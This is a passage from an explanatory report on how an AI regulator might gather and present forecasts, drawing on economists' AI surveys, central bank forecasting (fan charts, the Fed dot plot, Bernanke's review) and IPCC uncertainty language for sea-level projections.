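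Disagreement about AI progress matters so little because the economists expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. Moving from 6.7% to 20% raises expected growth by only about 0.13 points. Their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario differed far more, with the middle half running from 2.9% to 4.5%. Results from LEAP, the institute's regular AI panel, support this explanation. In February 2026 its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% probability, twice the figure in this survey, but still expected growth of 2.5%.

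The method would give the opposite answer for people who thought AI would change the economy more. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two invented forecasters. One gives rapid AI progress a 10% chance and expects 6% growth if it happens, while the other gives it a 40% chance and expects 8%. Both expect growth of about 2% otherwise. In this example, disagreement about the scenario accounts for 11% of the variance and disagreement about the outcome for only 3%. The chance of a mass-casualty attack may well depend much more on AI's abilities than economic growth does, so a regulator shouldn't assume that a panel on catastrophic risk would divide in the same way as the economists.

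The calculation also understates disagreement about AI progress, because it compares the rapid scenario with the other two combined. If one person is almost certain that progress will be slow and another is almost certain that it will be moderate, they disagree about AI, but the calculation counts this as a difference about economics. The effect on the growth results is probably small, since the economists' median growth forecasts for the slow and moderate scenarios were 2.0% and 2.6%. Karger and his coauthors also note that each scenario combines software, research and robotics, so two people may have imagined different things under the same label. They think this mattered little, because most respondents who explained how they departed from the descriptions expected faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

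### What a single probability leaves out

A forecaster who estimates growth can give a range, but one who estimates whether an AI-assisted attack will kill more than 50 people by 2030 has only two outcomes to consider. The variance of a yes-or-no forecast is p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability. A 10% forecast therefore has a variance of 0.09, whether the forecaster has studied the question for years or is guessing. Total variance can still be split into disagreement between forecasters and uncertainty within each forecast, but the second part depends only on the probabilities and doesn't show how well supported they are.

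Suppose a terrorism researcher and a security tester both put the risk of an attack using a model at 10%. The researcher's figure depends on how many groups want to carry out such an attack, which no test of the model will reveal. The tester thinks the risk depends almost entirely on whether attackers can get past the model's safeguards, and puts it at 42% if they can and 2% if they can't. The tester gives them a 20% chance of getting past the safeguards, so the overall forecast is 0.2 × 42% + 0.8 × 2% = 10%.

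The two forecasts are equally useful to an official who has to decide today. If there is time for a two-week test of the safeguards, the tester's forecast is more useful, because the result would move it to 42% or 2%, and the official would probably act differently in each case. The researcher's forecast would stay at 10% either way.

The regulator should ask every forecaster which finding would change their forecast most, how likely that finding is, and what they would forecast with and without it. The organisers can check that the two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely the finding is, average to the forecaster's overall probability. Karger and his coauthors ran similar checks and invited respondents to revise forecasts that failed. A range alone, such as 2% to 42%, is less useful because it doesn't tell officials what evidence would resolve the uncertainty.

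Ranges are more informative for quantities that someone can later measure. Alongside the question about an attack, the regulator could ask forecasters how many hours skilled testers will need to get past the safeguards, or how many months will pass before anyone can download an equally capable model, and request a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile for each.

Written reasons show why forecasters chose their numbers, so an official who doubts a reason knows which forecasts to question. In the 2026 survey, economists explained why they expected rapid AI progress to raise growth so little. The most common reason was that new technologies spread slowly, as electricity and the personal computer did, and others mentioned limited supplies of energy and chips. Answering in this much detail takes forecasters hours, so a regulator should ask for it only when the answer could change a decision.

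## Conditional forecasts in central banks

Central banks need forecasts because a rise in interest rates has most of its effect on inflation one or two years later. A committee that waited until inflation was high would act too late. An AI regulator has a similar reason to look ahead, since it can do little about a dangerous capability once the model's weights are public. Central bank forecasts differ in who makes them and in what they assume.

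### Surveys, staff forecasts and policymakers' projections

The surveys of professional forecasters in the last section collect forecasts from people outside the central banks. The Philadelphia Fed, a regional bank of the US Federal Reserve (the Fed), runs the American survey every quarter, and the European Central Bank runs its own. Most respondents are economists at banks, consultancies, universities and research institutes. The central banks publish the average or median answer, the spread of the answers, and the average of the probability distributions. Researchers can also download each person's answers, identified by a code number instead of a name.

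No rule gives these surveys any weight in the interest-rate decision. Staff report the results to the rate-setters, who watch in particular whether outsiders still expect inflation to return to its target. The New York Fed's trading desk also surveys financial firms. Its *Survey of Market Participants* (2024) states that policymakers take no part in designing the questions, which never presume a particular policy action. Otherwise, respondents could read the questions as hints about the next decision.

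Staff forecasts come from the central bank's own economists. Fed staff prepare one before each rate meeting. The minutes summarise it three weeks later, and the full document stays confidential for about five years. The European Central Bank publishes its staff's projections every quarter, but the council that sets interest rates does not have to agree with them.

At the Bank of England, staff and policymakers write the forecast together. After the Bank badly underestimated the inflation of 2021 and 2022, it asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Fed, to review the process. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), describes how staff start work about six weeks before the Monetary Policy Committee meets and write the first draft. The committee's nine members, who set the interest rate, revise the draft with staff and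 approve the final version. The Bank calls the result the committee's "best collective judgement". Nobody has defined this phrase, but Bernanke takes it to mean that all the members, or perhaps a majority, are comfortable with the forecast's broad outlines. The members vote individually on the interest rate, but the forecast doesn't show how far they disagreed about the economy.

The Fed keeps its policymakers' answers separate. Four times a year it asks each of its 19 rate-setters what growth, unemployment and inflation they expect, and what interest rate they think would be appropriate at the end of this year and of the next two or three. It then publishes the "dot plot", a chart that shows each rate as an unlabelled dot, along with the median, the full range, and a narrower range that leaves out the three highest and three lowest answers. Only 12 of the 19 vote at any one meeting, and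 the chart does not show which dots are theirs. Voters don't have to vote for the rates they submitted.

The dots show how much officials disagree but not how uncertain each one is, so the Fed also publishes a range based on how far past forecasts have missed. In December 2018 the median dot for the end of 2021 was 3.1%, and the 70% range ran from 0.7% to 5.5%, according to the economics blog Money and Banking. The actual rate at the end of 2021, after the pandemic began, was close to zero.

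| Forecast | Who supplies the numbers | Interest rate they assume | Spread the central bank publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys of professional forecasters | Outside economists | Whatever each respondent expects | Spread of the answers, average probability distribution |
| Fed staff forecast | Fed economists | A path that the staff choose | Ranges, after about five years |
| Bank of England forecast at the time of Bernanke's review | Staff and committee together | The path that financial markets expect | A fan chart around one forecast |
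| Fed dot plot | Each rate-setter separately | The path each considers right | Every dot, and a range based on past errors |

The interest-rate assumptions make the dot plot harder to read than it looks. Two policymakers who both forecast 2% inflation, one assuming an interest rate of 5% and the other 3%, disagree sharply about how the economy works. If the Fed publishes only the median inflation forecast and the median rate, outsiders can't tell which forecast goes with which rate.

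### When the committee does not believe its own assumption

A conditional forecast predicts what would happen if a stated assumption held, whether or not the forecaster believes the assumption, while an unconditional forecast predicts what will happen. Any central bank forecast of inflation depends on the interest rate, which the central bank itself sets. The Bank of England's main forecast assumes that the rate will follow the path that financial markets expect. This means the Bank's rate-setting committee does not have to announce its plans, but it causes problems when the committee thinks the markets are wrong.

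In November 2022, UK inflation was above 10%, the Bank of England had just raised its interest rate to 3%, and markets expected the rate to peak at about 5¼% the following year. On that assumption, the Bank forecast that inflation would fall to about zero within three years, far below its 2% target. Most of its Monetary Policy Committee expected a lower peak, so the Bank's main forecast described the result of a policy that the committee did not intend to follow. The rate did peak at 5.25%, in August 2023, as markets had expected.

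Bernanke recommended putting less emphasis on this forecast and warning readers clearly whenever the committee disagrees with one of its assumptions. He advised against quietly adjusting other parts of the forecast to offset the disagreement, because that would mislead markets about which interest rate path would bring inflation back to target. A more radical option would be for the committee to publish its own interest rate forecast, as several other central banks do, either as a joint judgement or by combining the members' individual forecasts. Bernanke left this decision for later.

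Forecasts of AI risk contain a similar assumption. Someone who estimates the probability of a disaster by 2030 has to guess how governments will respond to earlier warnings, and the panel's organisers will not know what each person guessed unless they ask.

### How the fan charts worked

From 1996 the Bank of England drew its inflation forecasts as fan charts, with coloured bands that widen from the latest figure into the future. In later versions, the darkest band contained 30% of the probability, the next pair of bands brought the total to 60%, and the outermost pair to 90%. The Bank left the remaining 10% blank, so the chart did not show how bad an extreme outcome might be.

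For each future quarter, the committee chose the most likely value of inflation, the amount of uncertainty, and whether inflation was more likely to be above or below the most likely value. The Bank began with the size of its past forecast errors and adjusted the width using judgement. Its distribution, the two-piece normal, joins the left half of one bell curve to the right half of another. If μ is the most likely value and σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads below and above it, the probability of an outcome above μ is σ₂/(σ₁ + σ₂), and the mean is

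μ + √(2/π) × (σ₂ − σ₁)

Suppose the most likely inflation rate is 2%, with a spread of 1 percentage point below it and 1.5 above. Inflation then has a 60% chance of exceeding 2%, and the mean forecast is 2.4%. The darkest band of the fan chart runs from 1.6% to 2.6%, and the whole fan from 0.4% to 4.5%. Two committees could therefore agree that 2% is the most likely outcome but choose different interest rates because one sees a greater risk of high inflation.

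Bernanke called for the Bank to abolish the charts. He argued that they had weak conceptual foundations, added little to what the Bank could say more directly, and attracted little public attention. He also recommended dropping the mean forecasts and devoting a section of the quarterly report to risks and past errors.

The Bank's method for building the charts has at least two weaknesses. If it bases the width on errors from calm years, the fan will be too narrow when a large shock comes, unless the committee foresees the need to widen it. The forecast also assumes that interest rates will follow the path markets expect. When the committee doubts that path, the published distribution isn't anyone's real estimate of the probabilities.

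The main argument for keeping fan charts is that outsiders can check them. Out of 40 quarterly outcomes, about 12 should fall in the darkest band and about 4 outside the fan altogether. If 15 fall outside, the Bank has been overconfident. Published past errors show how uncertain forecasts have usually been, but not whether the committee thinks the coming year is riskier than usual. Without fan charts, the committee would have to describe that risk in words, which outsiders couldn't score against outcomes.

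The Bank committed to act on all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations, and in its reply (Bank of England, 2024) it conceded that fan charts had not been an effective way to tell the public about risks. But it also said that it needed to consider carefully whether scenarios could adequately replace them.

### Scenarios

A scenario is a conditional forecast that the central bank publishes alongside its main one to show what would happen under a different assumption. The Bank already published one that assumed a constant interest rate. Bernanke wanted the committee to use scenarios regularly, both to compare interest-rate policies and to show the effect of outside shocks, such as energy prices 20% above the main assumption. Scenarios could also test what a policy would do if the committee had misunderstood the economy, for instance if wages responded more strongly to inflation than it believed.

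The last use matters most when people disagree about how the world works. Suppose a committee's main forecast has inflation returning to 2%, but a scenario in which wages respond more strongly has it stuck at 4%. Members might choose a slightly higher interest rate as insurance, even if they think the scenario unlikely. Scenarios also give members with different views something specific to argue about. In May 2025 the Bank published one scenario in which weak demand lowered inflation and another in which inflation proved more persistent. At that meeting, five members voted for a quarter-point cut, two for a larger cut and two for no change.

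A scenario without a probability shows how large a problem could be but not how much attention it deserves. An AI regulator could publish a frightening scenario to justify a restriction or a mild one to justify doing nothing, and neither would count as a failed forecast if it never happened. Committing to a set of scenarios in advance would make this kind of selection harder. Bernanke preferred to let the committee choose the most informative scenarios each time, which makes them more relevant but leaves more room for such selection. Where possible, a regulator should ask its panel how likely each scenario is.

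### Learning from forecast errors

Bernanke also wanted staff to track their forecast errors, find out what caused them, and report regularly to the committee. The Bank responded in 2026 with a new Forecast Evaluation Report, which is broader than the annual review of errors it used to publish. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) explains the methods, which the Bank has also released as free software.

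The Bank applies three main kinds of test. Tests of accuracy measure how close the forecasts came to the outcomes, usually in comparison with other forecasts. Tests of bias check whether the forecasts were too high or too low on average. Tests of efficiency check whether the forecasters made good use of what they knew. A standard test fits the line

outcome = a + b × forecast + error

to past data. Good forecasts should give a close to 0 and b close to 1. If b is 0.5, the forecasters have been predicting swings twice as large as those that occurred. Another test examines revisions. If forecasters who raise their forecast this quarter usually raise it again next quarter, they are reacting too slowly. Bernanke suspected the Bank of something similar, because staff built each forecast by making small changes to the previous one.

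The Bank also compares its forecasts with those of simple models, including one that predicts a variable from its own past values. The simple models would have missed the 2022 surge in energy prices too, so the comparison helps to distinguish poor forecasting from shocks that were hard to predict.

Evaluating a conditional forecast also requires checking its assumptions. If a central bank forecasts 4% inflation, raises interest rates in response and gets 2%, the forecast may still have been good. Staff can check by rerunning the forecast with the interest rates and energy prices that actually occurred. Suppose the published forecast was 3%, the rerun gives 6% and actual inflation was 9%. Half of the error came from wrong assumptions about interest rates and energy prices, and the other half from the model, staff judgement or other shocks. In late 2021 the Bank of England forecast much lower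 inflation than the UK went on to have, and its staff attribute roughly half of that error to energy price rises linked to Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The Bank's forecasting record varies by period and variable. Abiry and colleagues describe an internal evaluation of forecasts up to 2014, which found that the Bank's growth and inflation forecasts were more accurate than those of private forecasters and other central banks at most horizons. Its wage and unemployment forecasts were somewhat biased. Staff research with data up to 2024 also found some bias in the growth forecasts, and signs that the Bank had underestimated how quickly interest rates affect the economy.

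Bernanke found that the Bank's accuracy worsened sharply after the pandemic began, but so did that of the six other central banks he examined and of other UK forecasters. Forecasters with similar models and data can all be wrong together, so the Bank's methods could be flawed even though it did no worse than its peers. Bernanke acknowledged this, saying that any deficiencies in method were common to central banks and not unique to the Bank. Similarly, an AI panel's methods could be flawed even if it did no worse than other AI panels.

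### The missing dot

On 17 June 2026 Kevin Warsh, the new chair of the Fed, declined to submit an interest-rate projection, leaving the dot plot with 18 dots. *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review* (Saphir, 2026) reports that he encouraged colleagues to keep submitting theirs but objected to the projections as currently structured. Warsh has long argued that forward guidance, the practice of signalling future interest rates, ties policymakers to a path even when the data change. In April he told senators, "I don't believe in forward guidance" (quoted in Money and Banking, *Warsh's Communications Dilemma*, 2026).

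Warsh submitted no projection, and this affected the published median. Nine of the 18 policymakers who did expected to raise rates by the end of the year, eight expected no change and one expected a cut. The Fed's target range was 3.50% to 3.75%, so no change meant a midpoint of 3.625% and one quarter-point rise meant 3.875%. The median of an even number of answers is halfway between the middle two, which here was 3.75%. This matches the rounded 3.8% that Warsh announced, according to the Federal Reserve's *Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference* (2026), although no policymaker projected that rate. The median would have been about 3.6% if Warsh had projected no change or a cut, and about 3.9% if he had projected a rise. A regulator that reports a panel's median should therefore also report who did not answer.

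The same projections show how quickly forecasts can go out of date. In March the median policymaker expected inflation of 2.7% at the end of the year. By June, after the war with Iran had pushed up fuel prices, the median was 3.6%. In the opinion piece *The Fed's forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, Hoffman (2026) argues that the Fed forecasts badly and that the dots are more trouble than they are worth.

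Other critics want the Fed to disclose more. In August 2026 Money and Banking recommended publishing each policymaker's interest-rate path next to the same person's forecasts of inflation, unemployment and growth. Readers could then see whether two policymakers who both forecast 2% inflation assumed the same interest rates. The blog also recommended naming the policymakers, so that outsiders could see whose view of the economy had held up, though it expected the committee to resist this most. But naming them could make them more reluctant to change their minds. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Fed, worries about a return to the secrecy of more than 30 years ago, according to American Banker's *Talk less, smile more*.

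Warsh appointed a task force to review the Fed's communications, including the dot plot. The Federal Reserve's *Communications* (2026) lists its leaders as Peter Fisher, a professor of business practice, Arminio Fraga, a former head of Brazil's central bank, and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England. In June Warsh said a new framework might be in place by the end of the year. The Fed still published projections from its September meeting. On 12 November the economist Martin Barnes called the dots "a step too far" in a guest post for Kotok's *The Fed* (2026), and he was still discussing what the task forces might conclude.

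### How markets read the dots

Warsh's complaint would be stronger if investors treated the dots as promises. Federal Reserve economists, including Thomas King and Stefania D'Amico, tested whether they do in *How Do Market Expectations React to the FOMC Dot Plot?* (2026), published as a Chicago Fed article and a New York Fed staff report. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) is the Fed's rate-setting committee. Using data from September 2015 to June 2026, the economists calculated the surprise in the median dot by subtracting the median that investors had expected, as measured by the New York Fed's survey, from the actual median. They then measured how much market expectations of interest rates moved on the same day.

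If investors saw the dots as commitments, a surprise of 25 basis points (a quarter of a percentage point) should have moved market expectations by 25. It moved them by only about 5. The result was almost the same when the economists looked only at the 30 minutes around the release, which excludes most other news. Surprises in the Fed's growth and inflation forecasts explained little of the movement. The economists conclude that investors treat the dots as uncertain conditional forecasts and learn from them mainly how the Fed would respond to economic conditions. The small reaction could also mean that investors doubt the Fed's judgement, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

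Market expectations kept moving afterwards. In the economists' model, a surprise about interest rates two years ahead raises expectations by about 18 basis points within two quarters, and the actual rate ends up higher by about the same amount. The estimate is rough, with a 90% range about 40 basis points wide, but it suggests that the dots contain information and that markets absorb it slowly. Disagreement among the policymakers made little difference to the initial reaction.

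The dots also influence outside forecasts. Engstrom (2026), in *Anchored to the Dot Plot*, finds that official guidance can make outside forecasts of interest rates more accurate on average but slower to respond to news. Milo (2026), in *Fed Communication and Market Attention*, studied more than 300,000 reports by professional forecasters and found that Fed communications drew their attention towards the Fed and away from their own research on the economy. Their forecasts of the Fed's interest rate improved, but their forecasts of the economy got worse and moved closer to the Fed's. When a central bank publishes its view before consulting outsiders, their forecasts therefore partly reflect that view.

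### The conditions that make this work

Central banks find out quickly whether they were wrong. Statistical agencies publish inflation figures every month, and the Bank of England's committee meets eight times a year, so it can correct a mistaken rate change within weeks. An AI regulator would get similarly quick feedback on technical questions but not on mass-casualty attacks, and it could not reverse the release of a model that anyone can download.

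Central banks also have long forecasting records. The Bank of England has published forecasts every quarter since it adopted an inflation target in 1992, more than 130 rounds in all. But its longest forecasts cover three years and overlap, so the record contains only about eleven separate three-year periods, almost all of them before the shocks of 2021 and 2022. A regulator that started a quarterly panel in 2027 would reach 130 rounds around 2060. By then AI models would have changed so much that the panel's early errors would be little guide to the size of its next one.

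The third condition is that the same people forecast and decide. The Fed's policymakers know what they would do if inflation rose, which is much of why the dot plot is useful to markets. An outside AI panel would have to guess what the regulator will do, so the organisers should state an assumed policy in each question. One advantage of an outside panel is that it lacks the reason for optimism that policymakers have when they forecast the results of their own decisions. To keep that advantage, an AI regulator that also makes its own risk estimates should collect the panel's answers before it publishes those estimates.

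## Likelihood and confidence in climate assessments

Central banks can check their forecasts within a few years, but climate projections for 2100 cannot be checked in time for the people who must act on them. Climate scientists have therefore developed a way to report both how probable a finding is and how good the evidence for it is.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports to 195 member governments on the state of climate research. Its volunteer authors, working in a team for each chapter, assess published studies. The IPCC does no research of its own. When a chapter calls an outcome "likely", the team has read the studies, argued about them and agreed on that word, without checking whether two-thirds of the authors expect the outcome or taking the median of their probabilities.

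### The two scales

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defined the likelihood and confidence scales, and its rules for choosing a word from them fill only a few pages.

Confidence describes how far readers can rely on a finding, on a five-level scale from "very low" to "very high". Author teams first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Robust evidence usually means several independent lines of good evidence that point the same way. Better evidence and closer agreement should raise confidence, but no formula sets the level, so two teams could give the same combination different levels. If a team can't settle on a level, it reports only the two ratings. A regulator might say "limited evidence, high agreement" about a new AI safeguard that only its developer has tested,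 if everyone who has seen the results thinks it works.

Confidence is not a probability, so "high confidence" does not mean 80%. Probabilities belong to the likelihood scale:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

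The bands overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is formally both "very likely" and "likely". Mastrandrea and his coauthors preferred an exact range, such as 90–95%, or a full distribution when authors know enough to give one.

What the authors may report depends on what they know about the quantity in question:

| What the authors know | What they may report |
|---|---|
| The processes are poorly understood or hard to measure | Evidence and agreement only |
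| The direction of a change, or its rough size | Confidence, if possible |
| A range | A likelihood for the range, if possible, and otherwise confidence |
| The probability of an event, or a full distribution | The probability or distribution, provided that confidence is high or very high |

A likelihood given without a confidence level therefore means that the authors have at least high confidence in it. They may take a probability from a formal survey of experts, but only if they have that much confidence in it. They may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. A member of an AI panel who answers 50% because they have no better idea makes this mistake.

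Mastrandrea and his coauthors also warned that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They advised, but did not require, each author to write down a private judgement before the discussion starts. The published report gives the team's verdict without the individual judgements behind it. A "traceable account" in the chapter explains the evidence and the reasons for the rating.

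### Review and approval

Outside experts and governments comment on draft chapters over several rounds. In the seventh assessment, now under way, experts could comment on the first draft of the physical science volume from 10 August to 2 October 2026 (IPCC, 2026).

At the end of an assessment, government delegates meet the lead authors and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They must reach consensus, and the wording must be consistent with the chapters, which governments accept as a whole. A government that has approved the summary finds it hard to dispute the science afterwards. But delegates with an interest in the result can press for milder wording or for leaving a sentence out.

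Authors have not applied the two scales consistently. In the fourth assessment, in 2007, the three working groups used different measures of certainty, and the group on cutting emissions used only the ratings of evidence and agreement. The 2010 rules were meant to fix this. Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both*, notes that critics still found inconsistent use in the fifth assessment, and that the distinctions between the scales remained unclear. He examined three later special reports and found that authors' growing reliance on confidence terms had continued. That makes sense if they often lack the evidence for a probability, but it gives readers fewer statements they can later check.

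The IPCC kept the 2010 rules for its sixth assessment, and there is no sign yet that the seventh will replace them. The IPCC reported that in March 2026 governments postponed a review of its principles and procedures to future sessions and had not yet agreed a timetable for the seventh assessment. Any new rules on uncertainty would now reach authors after they had written a full draft.

### Sea-level rise and the ice sheets

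Sea-level rise shows how the scales work when experts disagree about the science itself. Scientists can project fairly well how much warming water will expand and glaciers will melt, but changes in the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica are much harder to project. Most of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on ground below sea level, and floating ice shelves around its edge hold it back. If the shelves broke up, the ice behind them could flow into the sea much faster, though nobody has observed this happening to a whole ice sheet.

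*Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer et al., 2023) traces the IPCC's wording on this danger through seven reports. The 1990, 1995 and 2001 reports all treated a poorly understood event as improbable. In 1990 the IPCC called a rapid collapse within a century "unlikely". In 1995 it wrote that ignorance limited its ability to quantify the risk, but still said a major sea-level rise from a collapse by 2100 had a low likelihood. In 2001 it chose "very unlikely".

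By 2007 satellites and field teams had seen changes that the ice-sheet models could not explain, and the IPCC declined to give any likelihood or best estimate for sea-level rise. It estimated that faster ice flow might add up to 17 centimetres by the 2090s but left this out of its totals. Some scientists thought this was courageous, while others expected it to confuse readers. Kopp and his coauthors think some users may have planned only for the part of the rise that the IPCC had quantified. The British government's 2009 assessment avoided this problem by comparing the IPCC figures, including the extra ice flow, with its own high-end scenario.

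The 2013 report brought back likely ranges and caused a different misunderstanding. Its sea-level authors called the range that covered 90% of the model results only "likely", because they judged that the models understated the uncertainty. They meant a probability of about 66%, but the formal scale defines "likely" as at least 66%. Kopp and colleagues looked at five regional assessments that used these numbers without an IPCC author on the team. Four took the range to have a 90% probability, one used the formal definition, and none used the intended meaning. In 2019 the IPCC defined a likely range as the 17th to the 83rd percentile. An AI regulator should print the percentiles next to the word, since professional planners misread it even though it had a published definition.

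### Asking ice-sheet experts for probabilities

With the models in doubt, Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall asked experts directly, and in 2013 they published the answers of 13 specialists, half of those they had approached. Each specialist gave a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for how fast each of three ice sheets (Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica) would be raising sea level in 2100. Bamber and Aspinall combined the answers using Cooke's performance weights, then converted the rates into a total rise. Their median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution by 2100 was 29 centimetres, and their 95th percentile was 84 centimetres.

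Two critics objected in 2015 that the pooled figures hid how far the experts disagreed, especially about the upper end for Antarctica. A few people with very high estimates had happened to receive large weights. When the critics weighted everyone equally, they got 53 centimetres at the 95th percentile, with the middle half of expert opinion ranging from 38 to 77. They also showed that the original 84 centimetres could become anything from about 70 to 120, depending on how yearly rates were converted to a total, even if no expert changed an answer.

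Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”* that the critics had misunderstood the weights, which came from test questions, not from the experts' ratings of themselves. They added that the critics' method amounted to averaging percentiles, which had done badly in earlier studies. They also denied that there had been two schools of thought with ranges that did not overlap, and wrote that they would have gone back to the experts if there had been.

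The reply explains well how to compute an average, but it doesn't address the complaint that any average hides the spread. A planner who saw only the figure of 84 could not know that it depended on a few people's answers. The easiest remedy is to publish the individual answers, as the researchers did in their next study.

For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues questioned 22 experts at two-day workshops in Washington and near London. They asked separately about snowfall, melting and the flow of ice into the sea for each ice sheet. They also fixed the temperature at either 2°C or 5°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100, so that the answers would reflect the experts' views about ice and not about how strongly the climate responds to emissions. Someone designing an AI panel could similarly specify a model's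 capabilities and ask only about the harm.

| Warming by 2100 | Median rise from ice sheets | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

Adding the other causes of sea-level rise brought the 95th percentile of the total above 2 metres in the warmer case. The experts had become less certain since the 2013 IPCC report, mainly because of what they had learned about how ice might flow. More research can widen the range of a forecast, so a regulator shouldn't promise that its estimates of AI risk will narrow as the science improves.

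The experts also judged how likely bad outcomes were to occur together. For example, they estimated how likely melting in Greenland is to exceed its 95th percentile if ice flow does. The chance would be 5% if the two were unrelated. In the supplement to *Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise from structured expert judgement*, by Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, the 95th percentile of the total for 2300 in the warmer case is 8.2 metres if the three ice sheets behave independently and 9.7 metres with the links the experts described. Adding up the three separate 95th percentiles gives 12.1 metres, which is too high. A regulator that adds up the upper estimates for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control would make the same error.

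The final estimates depend on only eight of the 22 experts. The researchers excluded two who had misread the questions, and twelve of the other 20 failed a lenient calibration test based on 16 questions. Two of the eight who passed received 58% of the weight. Giving the eight equal weights barely changes the estimates for 2100, but that comparison doesn't show how including the twelve who failed would have affected the results.

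### The low-confidence range

The IPCC's sixth assessment, published in 2021, considered four sets of sea-level projections that differed mainly in how they treated the ice sheets. Two came from large groups of ice-sheet models. One used a single Antarctic model in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight once the floating shelf in front of them is gone, a process whose importance scientists dispute. The last used the 2019 elicitation, which the assessment treated as one published study among others, giving it no special standing for being based on expert judgment.

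For each percentile, the assessment recorded the lowest and highest values that any of the four methods gave, rather than blending them. This produces a band, which statisticians call a probability box, instead of a curve. A wide band means that the methods disagree. The assessment gave medium confidence to a box around the two groups of models and low confidence to a second box around all four methods.

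The IPCC assigned a likelihood only to its medium-confidence projection of sea-level rise. Under very high emissions, the "likely" rise between 1995–2014 and 2100 is 0.63 to 1.01 metres. The low-confidence projection runs from 0.6 to 1.6 metres between the 17th and 83rd percentiles and reaches 2.3 metres at the 95th. The chapter also shows a survey of sea-level experts, and one caption describes the spread among the projections as "deep uncertainty" that comes from low agreement about the right models (IPCC).

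The chance that sea level will rise more than 1 metre by 2100 under very high emissions is 2% by one of the four methods and 51% by another. Blending the methods into a single curve would have given officials a figure in between and hidden that the answer depends mostly on which method they trust.

The summary for policymakers shows the low-confidence range as a dashed line beside the main projections, labelled "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline". The line follows the 83rd percentile of the low-confidence box. The label is unfortunate because few readers will look up the IPCC's definition, which includes outcomes whose probability is "not well known", and most will conclude that the outcome is improbable. But under the method that gives the highest 83rd percentile, the sea has a 17% chance of rising above the line if emissions are that high. Readers could easily repeat the mistake that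 IPCC authors made in the 1990s.

Kopp and his coauthors defend the new format, which several of them helped to design, but concede that nobody yet knows whether it leads to better planning. Kopp and Oppenheimer also worked on the 2019 elicitation.

### A proposal to fuse the projections

Grandey, Dauwels and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fusion of Probabilistic Projections of Sea-Level Rise* that planners need a "very likely" range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, for work such as designing flood barriers. The IPCC's sixth assessment did not give one, so the researchers combined the four methods into a single distribution.

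Their reasoning is that the model groups are the best guide to the middle of the distribution, while the disputed methods say something useful about the extremes. Let M(p) be the average of the two model groups at percentile p, and B(p) the outer edge of the low-confidence box, meaning its upper edge above the median and its lower edge below. The fused value is

F(p) = w(p) × M(p) + (1 − w(p)) × B(p)

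The weight w is 1 between the 17th and 83rd percentiles and falls linearly to 0 at the 0th and 100th. At the 95th percentile, w is 0.05/0.17, or about 0.29, so the outer edge gets the remaining 71% of the weight.

| Rise by 2100, very high emissions | Median | 17th–83rd percentile | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, medium confidence | 0.8 m | 0.6–1.0 m | none given |
| IPCC, low confidence | 0.9 m | 0.6–1.6 m | 2.3 m (95th percentile) |
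| Grandey and colleagues | 0.8 m | 0.6–0.9 m | 1.9 m (95th percentile) |

The fused very likely range is 0.5 to 1.9 metres, and the chance of more than 1 metre is 16%. van de Wal et al. (2022) worked with practitioners and used physical evidence to estimate a high end of 1.6 metres.

Anyone can recalculate the fusion with other weights. But the 1.9 metres depends largely on the researchers' decision to let the highest of the four methods dominate the upper tail, and they also chose the shape of w. If w had fallen to 0 at the 95th percentile instead of the 100th, the result would have been 2.3 metres. In an article for a general audience, Horton and Grandey say the range has a nine-in-ten chance of containing the outcome if emissions follow the scenario. That is true only if the weights are also right, which no one can check by observation before the end of the century.

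Grandey and his coauthors recognise much of this. They doubt that a panel such as the IPCC could easily agree on the weights, and recommend publishing the box or the separate methods alongside the fused curve. This is good advice for AI panels too. A regulator may well need one number to compare with a threshold, but it should be able to show what each group of forecasters would have told it.

### What coastal planners did with the upper range

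Planners rarely use a whole distribution. They pick a few heights based on how cautious they are. California's 2018 guidance took the projections that a scientific panel had prepared for the state and marked which ones to use. Projects that could tolerate some flooding were to use the 83rd percentile. For those where flooding would be disastrous, the state recommended an extreme scenario without a probability, based on a federal estimate that global sea level could plausibly rise 2.5 metres by 2100. New York City's panel published a similar scenario for rapid Antarctic melting.

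New Jersey's scientists gave the upper end of their likely range for sea-level rise a "<17% chance" of being exceeded. They used "less than" because the AR5-style projections and the elicitation of ice-sheet experts differed, and they wanted a figure that covered both. The state's guidance then told planners to consider the central estimate, the height with a less than 17% chance of being exceeded, and the height with a less than 5% chance, depending on how much risk they could accept. Maryland's panel first put its lower-confidence results in a table next to the main ones, then moved them into the text because it feared that readers would give both equal credit.

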